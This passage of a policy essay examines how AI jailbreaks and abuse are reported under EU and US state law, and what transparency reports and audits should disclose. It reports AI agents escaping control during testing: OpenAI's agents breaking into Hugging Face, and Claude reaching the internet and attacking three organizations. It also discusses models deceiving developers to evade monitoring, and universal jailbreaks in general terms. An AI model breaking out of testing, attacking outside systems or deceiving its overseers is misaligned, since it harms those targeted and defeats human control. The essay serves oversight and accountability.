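### Incidents defined by harm

The AI Act and the two state laws require developers to report incidents. The AI Act applies this duty to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in the state laws is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations.

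Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, adds deadlines for the first report:

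- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm

The code covers incidents in which the provider knows or has good reason to suspect that its model was involved.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a narrower definition. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

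- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting criminally without human oversight or escaping control.
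- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Our universal jailbreak meets none of these conditions. The last one doesn't require a victim, but it covers deception by the model, not by a user.

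The state threshold is so high that the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people, would probably fall below it even if ChatGPT had helped the shooter. Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, but a user's plan to kill someone wouldn't normally count as such an incident. The AI Act's threshold is lower, since a single death is enough if the model contributed to it.

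New York came close to requiring developers to report jailbreaks. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered critical failures of technical controls that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would arguably have qualified. The governor then negotiated changes, and the amended version uses California's definition of an incident instead. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that this version became law on March 27, 2026. Developers still have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

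The state definition is stricter than Anthropic's draft severity scale in how it treats public information. Both states exclude the risk from information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

### Other duties that might reveal a jailbreak

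The AI Office could still learn of our jailbreak through the AI Act's code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds. If a provider argued that its classifiers made the model safe to release, a universal jailbreak of those classifiers should lead to an update.

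The AI Office would then know about the jailbreak, but the public might not, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. The provider also first judges for itself whether its explanation is still valid. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

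California and New York require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card. The card might include a jailbreak that testers found before launch, but one found a week after launch could stay private until the next model. Each developer's own safety framework sets some of the criteria for whether retraining a classifier counts as a substantial modification.

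Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak would take a legal risk by announcing that nobody had found one, though it could probably stay silent legally.

Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks or face a fine. If a company promised in its framework to tell the government about universal jailbreaks, the state could enforce the promise. The threat of enforcement makes such promises more valuable, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave them out.

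An employee could report the jailbreak instead. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no similar protection.

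The law gives New York's new office the power to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to require jailbreak reports without a new law, although developers could challenge that interpretation in court.

### The first enforcement cases

The first cases to test the authorities' powers involve escapes by AI agents during testing rather than jailbreaks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January.

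The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the AI Office sent its requests because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The AI Office could ask similar questions about a jailbreak even if the provider had no duty to report it, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

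The companies may be able to rely on the Act's research exemption, since both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. This dispute would largely not arise if someone jailbroke a model already on the market.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit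 singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified.

No court has tested the allegation, and the two totals may rest on different definitions. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily have filled the gap, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

New York can't yet enforce the RAISE Act but is preparing to. The state has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

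### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires providers to report each case of apparent child sexual abuse material once they learn of it on their services, whether or not they know of any further harm. They don't have to search for it.

The law also lets providers decide most of what goes in a report, such as whether to include the image itself or details that would identify the user. This helps explain how Amazon could file so many reports that investigators couldn't use.

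If someone used a jailbreak to make an image generator produce such material, the provider would have to report the images it knew about. It wouldn't have to report the technique or warn other companies whose models might have the same weakness. If a researcher described the jailbreak without producing an image, the provider might not have to report anything.

### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It handles flaws in ordinary software rather than jailbreaks, for which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body.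 The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the program as voluntary and says details about it are "sparse".

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Government testers might find a jailbreak during that time, but the order doesn't require anyone to report or publish it. The order sets no fines and rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

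Anthropic's agreement to report malicious activity helped end the export controls on Fable 5. The agreement is closer to a disclosure duty than anything in the executive order, but it applies only to Anthropic.

### Comparing providers

The DSA comes closest to producing comparable figures, because companies publish under their own names and use the same categories. But OpenAI's 2025 data cover twelve months and Anthropic's cover eight, and the companies included different parts of their services. If both report on all of 2026, that will fix only the difference in reporting periods. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable between services or from one period to the next.

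NCMEC breaks its totals down by company, but differences in scanning and counting distort them. The AI Act doesn't require providers to publish incident counts.

The state reports will be even less useful for comparing providers, because officials must combine and anonymize the figures. The reports could show whether reported incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but not which developers had them. Because few companies train models this large and the threshold for an incident is so high, the first reports may contain very few cases or none.

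More states are adding their own rules. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says Illinois's SB 315 will take effect in 2027. The Trump administration would prefer a single federal law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. California and New York already allow their regulators to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least about as strict as their own. A single national rule would give every developer the same definition and deadline, but readers could compare developers only if the government also published the results with each developer's name.

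## What should a transparency report disclose, and what should it hold back?

A transparency report is a regular public summary of a provider's abuse figures. The law determines only a small part of what providers publish about abuse, and there is no agreed format for the rest. Customers, journalists and legislators read these reports for different reasons, but most want to know how much abuse there is, how hard the safeguards are to beat, how fast the provider fixes flaws, and whom it blocks by mistake.

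### Which figures would answer those questions?

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Washington advocacy group CDT, argued that legislators need to know how common each kind of harm is before they can decide where to spend limited resources. The nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organizations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and found that providers report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Even for child sexual abuse material, providers publish how many reports they file, not how common the material is. A complete disclosure would include the volume of use, a sampled estimate of prevalence with its error range, and bans sorted by cause and by how the provider detected the abuse.

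These counts should leave out the provider's own tests. *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, recommends separating material produced in red-teaming from material that came from users. Without that split, a company that doubles its testing may seem to have a growing problem.

Readers need to know how many hours testers spent, how many attempts they made, what access they had, what counted as success, and the results, including failures, to judge how hard the safeguards are to beat. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that testers should make clear what they were testing for and what kind of user they were imitating. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release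 and one without safety filters. A report should state which of these two versions each result came from. It should also give separate results for each major version of the service, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends.

Time to fix should run from when a report arrives until the repaired system passes a retest that includes variations of the attack. If it ran from confirmation instead, a provider could take weeks to confirm each report and still look fast.

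The provider also has to count the jailbreaks it hasn't fixed when it reports how long fixes take, because counting only the fixed ones would reward it for leaving the hardest flaws open. Suppose researchers report nine serious jailbreaks in six months. The provider fixes six, in 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, and the other three are still open after 90 days. The median for the six it fixed is 5 days. For all nine, the median is 8 days and the longest wait is more than 90 days.

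Finally, a transparency report should disclose how often the provider wrongly bans accounts and refuses harmless requests. For bans, it should include the number of appeals and reversals, and the results of rechecking a random sample. For refusals, it should give the share of harmless requests refused in each subject, since an overall average can hide heavy blocking in fields such as virology.

### What existing proposals ask for

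The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for such reports while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, they asked companies to define each kind of harmful output and explain how they detect it, report how often it occurred, describe how they enforce any rule against it, and analyze how well their filters work. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) took social media as its model, where regular reports on takedowns and government requests were already standard.

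Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies could produce the statistics from a small sample of conversations. This is true for common problems, such as wrong medical advice, but measuring rare abuse requires a very large sample or one weighted toward suspicious conversations. Their four items also leave out how quickly a company repairs its filters and how often it punishes the wrong person.

The best-known attempt to measure openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has similar gaps. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. A few indicators concern abuse, such as whether a company publishes statistics on enforcing its usage policy, discloses misuse incidents, or runs a bug bounty that covers its model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published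 evaluations of how well their mitigations worked. No indicator specifically covers how common abuse is, how often users are wrongly banned or how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, and the 2025 edition dropped earlier indicators on appeals.

A company earns a point in the index for disclosing something, even if what it discloses isn't reassuring. On some indicators, it can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. Customers can download IBM's flagship model and run it themselves, so IBM can't see much of how they use it. IBM's score reflects its openness about how it built the model, but readers can learn little about abuse from the score.

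The index also shows how a change of method can obscure a trend. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but it is hard to tell how much of that drop is a real decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse, and some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power it used for training. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine stayed the same, and some of the revised ones were stricter. The 2025 index also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them came last.

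Public scoring can still bring out new information. In 2024, when companies prepared their own reports for the index, they disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But keeping companies involved is difficult. Fourteen of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted took part that year, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. The latest edition covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, so it doesn't reflect later disclosures.

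More recent proposals come closer to supplying the missing figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak is severe. A researcher who disputed the grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the case would be counted in published totals. A company that habitually underrated the severity of its jailbreaks would then leave a visible record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want their proposed clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

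*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected bounty reports, explaining each decision and removing anything dangerous. This would save researchers from working on flaws that don't qualify. It would also help outsiders interpret a low number of rewards, such as OpenAI's six.

### A specimen report

The table combines these proposals into one report, and its last column shows how much of each line the large providers already publish. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) comes closest to the proposed disclosures on bans and appeals. OpenAI's equivalent page covers government data requests and child-safety reports but gives no totals for bans or appeals. Google has published detailed accounts of how attackers use Gemini, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)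 records no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

| Line | What a reader can infer | How it could mislead | Published now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | Whether bans are growing faster than the service | One business account can outweigh thousands of casual users | Rough totals only |
| Sampled prevalence, with error range | How common abuse is, including what the filters missed | An average hides rare but grave cases | Not for abuse; OpenAI has done it for users in distress |
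| Bans by cause and detection method | Which rules people break and which safeguards notice | Returning offenders count many times | Anthropic gives total bans without causes, and splits only its child-safety reports by method |
| Appeals and reversals | How many mistakes the provider corrects | Many wrongly banned people never appeal | Anthropic |
| Recheck of randomly chosen bans | The share of all bans that were wrong | Reviewers may repeat the original error | No known example |
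| Harmless requests refused, by subject | Who bears the cost of strict filters | Test questions may be easier than real ones | Partly, in system cards |
| Testing hours, attempts and access | How much effort the safeguards withstood | Weak testers make a system look strong | Partly, in system cards and research papers |
| Confirmed jailbreaks, by severity | Whether serious failures still happen | More testing finds more of them | No regular totals |
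| Median and longest time to fix, and number still open | How long attackers can use a known flaw | Blocking one wording may count as a fix | No known example |
| Bounty reports received, accepted and paid | Whether outsiders get a fair hearing | New rules or rewards change the totals | Some rewards, but not rejections |
| Changes in method | Which figures are comparable with earlier ones | The provider may mention a change without estimating its effect | Partly, in OpenAI's EU report |
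| Known blind spots | What the other lines leave out | Vague wording can cover a large gap | Scattered across case studies and system cards |

Several of these items should cost a provider little. It presumably already records a reason for each ban and the date of each jailbreak report, so it could count bans by cause and calculate fix times without collecting new data. Measuring prevalence, rechecking bans and doing skilled testing take significant money and staff.

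The blind-spots line should contain numbers where possible. "Our prevalence estimate excludes 15% of conversations because we don't store them" lets a reader judge how far to trust the estimate, whereas "Some customers opt out of data storage" is almost useless.

### The specimen with invented numbers

Here is a short version for an imaginary provider over one year.

| Figure | January–June | July–December |
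|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| Abusive conversations per 100,000 (95% range) | 20 (16–24) | 12 (9–15) |
| Accounts banned for harmful use | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Accounts banned for other reasons | 160,000 | 210,000 |
| Appeals, and share that succeeded | 10,000 (10%) | 15,000 (10%) |
| Wrong bans in a random sample of 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 100 (5%) |
| Expert testing | 400 hours, testers saw the classifier's verdicts | 400 hours, testers didn't see them |
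| Universal jailbreaks found by these testers | 4 | 1 |
| Serious jailbreaks reported from all sources | 8 | 9 |
| Median time to fix a serious jailbreak | 9 days | 8 days |

If the provider defined abuse and labeled conversations the same way in both halves of the year, a reader can conclude that abuse became a smaller share of use, even though bans for harmful use more than doubled. The ranges for the two rates don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The total amount of abuse may not have fallen, though. Multiplying the rates by the number of conversations gives about 400,000 abusive conversations in the first half and 360,000 in the second, but the ranges around those totals, 320,000 to 480,000 and 270,000 to 450,000, overlap heavily.

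The figures also show that the provider banned more people by mistake. The error rates, applied to all bans, imply about 4,000 wrongful bans in the first period and 15,000 in the second. The success rate of appeals alone would not have revealed this increase, because it was 10% in both periods. Successful appeals reversed about 1,000 bans in the first period and 1,500 in the second, so the share of mistakes corrected fell from roughly a quarter to a tenth.

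Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first period and one in the second, but in the second period they could no longer see how the classifier judged their attempts. The drop may reflect better safeguards or the testers' reduced access, so it doesn't show that the safeguards became harder to beat. If the report left out this change in access, the drop would look like clear progress. The median time to fix fell by a day, but with so few jailbreaks that is probably noise.

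### What attackers could learn

Much of this information would also interest attackers. The time to fix indicates how long a new jailbreak is likely to keep working. Ban counts broken down by detection method show which kinds of evidence the provider relies on, and a list of blind spots suggests where abuse could go undetected.

Even a report of zero known unfixed jailbreaks can reveal useful information. If someone has privately found a universal jailbreak for biology, and the provider reports that it knows of no unfixed ones, that person learns that the jailbreak is still secret. The provider should worry more about this person than about ordinary readers.

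A provider can reduce the risk that its report helps attackers by delaying and aggregating what it discloses. It can wait until it has fixed a flaw before counting it, report open jailbreaks as one total across all types of harm, and publish ranges instead of exact numbers. It can also describe the size and general kind of its classifier's blind spots without naming the language or request format that the classifier handles badly.

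Delay makes the figures less useful, though, because models change so fast. If a provider replaced its main model every three months and held its figures back for six, customers would learn how a model's safeguards performed at launch only when its second successor was coming out. Providers should therefore delay only the figures that could help an attacker. They can publish bans by cause and the results of rechecks promptly, since hardly anyone could use them to get past a filter.

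Companies may also overestimate the danger of disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 developers disclosed how they protect their models from theft, even though the subject seems sensitive. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers think this level of disclosure reduces security little or not at all. But a general description of locks and access rules is less sensitive than a record of which attacks worked, so this example doesn't settle whether companies should publish details of successful jailbreaks.

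### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes. If they know that the provider reads random conversations to estimate how common abuse is, they may hold back even when they need help, and they gain nothing personally from a more accurate estimate.

Publishing small numbers also risks identifying people. If a provider reported one police referral in a country of 300,000 people, neighbors who had seen a police visit might guess whose conversation had been referred. A journalist could combine the figure with a court record and identify the person with near certainty.

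Partnership on AI concludes that companies hosting their own services can study why and how people use models without compromising privacy. Anthropic has done something like this by publishing patterns drawn from one million consumer conversations. This works well for common uses, where software can group thousands of similar conversations without anyone having to read a particular one. It works less well for rare abuse, because a person usually has to read the suspicious conversation to decide whether the user was planning harm or writing fiction.

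A provider can protect individuals in the published report by replacing small counts with "fewer than 10" or by combining several periods and countries. But these methods hide the cases that matter most. For example, the report would give detailed figures for fraud but count biological weapons cases under "other". A five-year total for weapons cases would be larger, but it would come too late to guide anyone.

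### Lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits, which may keep companies from answering jailbreak reports, can also discourage them from publishing figures. If a company reports that a serious jailbreak stayed open for 41 days, someone harmed on day 30 could cite the report in court as evidence that the company knew about the danger and failed to act. A competitor that never kept such records could say it didn't know. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise publishing less, and perhaps measuring less.

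Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies disclosed tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. They point out that capability results help sell a product, while risk results may attract lawsuits.

Delaying publication does little to protect a company from lawsuits, since victims usually have years to sue. Publishing only aggregate figures protects it somewhat more, because a median doesn't identify the jailbreak that harmed a particular person, but a court can order the company to hand over the underlying records. It would be better to require every provider to publish the same figures, so that honest providers aren't at a disadvantage.

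Legislators could also bar the use of the report as evidence in court. US law already gives some protection like this to safety analyses that hospitals share with patient-safety organizations, while leaving the original medical records available as evidence. A similar law for AI could protect the report's statistics but not the original jailbreak reports or the company's emails about them. If it protected more, injured people would lose evidence they need, and companies could keep damaging facts out of court by putting them in a transparency report.

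### Customers and competitors

Usage figures would show rivals which products and countries are worth competing for. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on use of its flagship model. Jailbreak counts could do even more commercial damage. A company that hires the best testers will find the most flaws, and a competitor that barely tests can then advertise its lower count. Publishing the counts could therefore lead companies to test less, even though it was meant to encourage testing.

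A provider can protect sales data by publishing ratios, such as bans per million accounts, but only if it leaves out the total number of bans or rounds both figures so much that small changes disappear. If it reports 300,000 bans and a rate of 500 bans per million accounts, anyone can calculate that it has 600 million accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individual companies might not benefit, but argue that consumers and the market as a whole would. They also expect secrecy to hurt companies' reputations once people value this information. So far, business customers seem to value it more than the public does. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such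 companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A common publication date would help, because no company would have to publish first. A rule against quoting a jailbreak count without the testing hours and access that produced it would also help, although no regulator could enforce it on social media.

### Figures that become targets

Once executives or regulators judge a provider by a number, its staff will look for the easiest way to improve that number. Suppose a jailbreak technique takes 40 days to fix. The provider blocks the reported wording in two days and closes the case. When researchers report four variations over the following weeks, the provider counts each as a new jailbreak and also blocks it in two days. Its transparency report shows five jailbreaks with a median fix time of two days, even though an attacker could use the technique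 for all 40.

A provider can manipulate other figures just as easily. It can make its appeal form longer so that fewer people complain, define abuse more narrowly so that prevalence falls, or grade a serious jailbreak as moderate. None of this requires a false statement, and each choice may have a respectable explanation, so outsiders would struggle to prove that the company made it to improve its figures.

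Publishing related figures together makes them harder to game. Fix times should appear next to the number of variations of the same problem found later, and appeal figures next to the results of a random recheck of bans. A provider that changes a definition should publish results under both the old and new versions for at least one period, so readers can see how much of the change in results came from the definition. But each safeguard makes the report longer and harder to read, and staff who know which figures are paired can still game both.

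### Confidential annexes

Some details are too dangerous or too personal to publish even after a delay. A provider could put these in an annex that only regulators see. The annex could include unfixed jailbreaks, the small categories left out of the public report, exact usage volume, and the settings at which the provider's classifiers block a request. A regulator with annexes from several companies could notice that three companies had received the same jailbreak, or that one had rated a problem as minor when the others rated it as severe. The confidential model reports that the EU's AI Office receives could be a starting point for such an annex.

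However, the public would have to trust the regulator, which may not have enough specialists to read what it receives. Partnership on AI observes that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favor private disclosure, which it argues can't create trust and accountability on its own. At a minimum, the regulator could publish which companies submitted an annex, whether it questioned any figures, and whether the annex contradicted the public report.

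An annex describing every unfixed jailbreak would also be an attractive target for theft. Providers could leave out working prompts and let officials inspect them on the company's premises. This protects the prompts but makes it harder for the regulator to test the same attack on other companies' models, which is one of the main benefits of collecting the information.

After the Fable 5 suspension, a company might also fear that officials could shut down its product if it disclosed a moderate flaw. Providers would probably be more candid if regulators said in advance how they would respond to flaws of each severity.

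### Outside audits

A mandatory report can still be inaccurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines disclosure of training data, describes a gap between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. It finds similar enforcement problems in US nutrition labeling, a popular model for AI transparency rules. Abuse figures are harder to check than training data disclosures or nutrition labels, because nobody outside the company can sample private conversations the way a laboratory can buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar.

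*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so they can verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full findings, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that already assess AI companies and might benefit from the plan, but companies have long let financial auditors examine confidential records on similar terms.

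An auditor of the specimen report could relabel part of the prevalence sample, recheck some bans, and confirm what access the testers had. The auditor could also pick closed jailbreak reports at random and try new variations on each, which would catch the provider that reported a fix in two days when the problem had lasted 40.

An audit proves less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. They say that AI companies today undergo audits at the lowest level at best, and they recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A determined company could therefore probably still hide a batch of embarrassing conversations from its auditor.

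Audits also go out of date. A provider can retrain a classifier the day after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks could cover the parts of the system that change often, while auditors could return for major releases and serious incidents. Figures for a completed period, such as the number of accounts banned last spring, are easier to audit because they don't change.

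An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for an auditor it expects to be lenient. The paper's remedies include disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and having a body oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of US public companies. The industry's view is more cautious. Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) says member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which seems to leave the choice with the companies.

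An auditor cannot recover information the provider never kept. If a company promises customers not to store their conversations, the auditor can check how many conversations the promise covers, but not how many were abusive.
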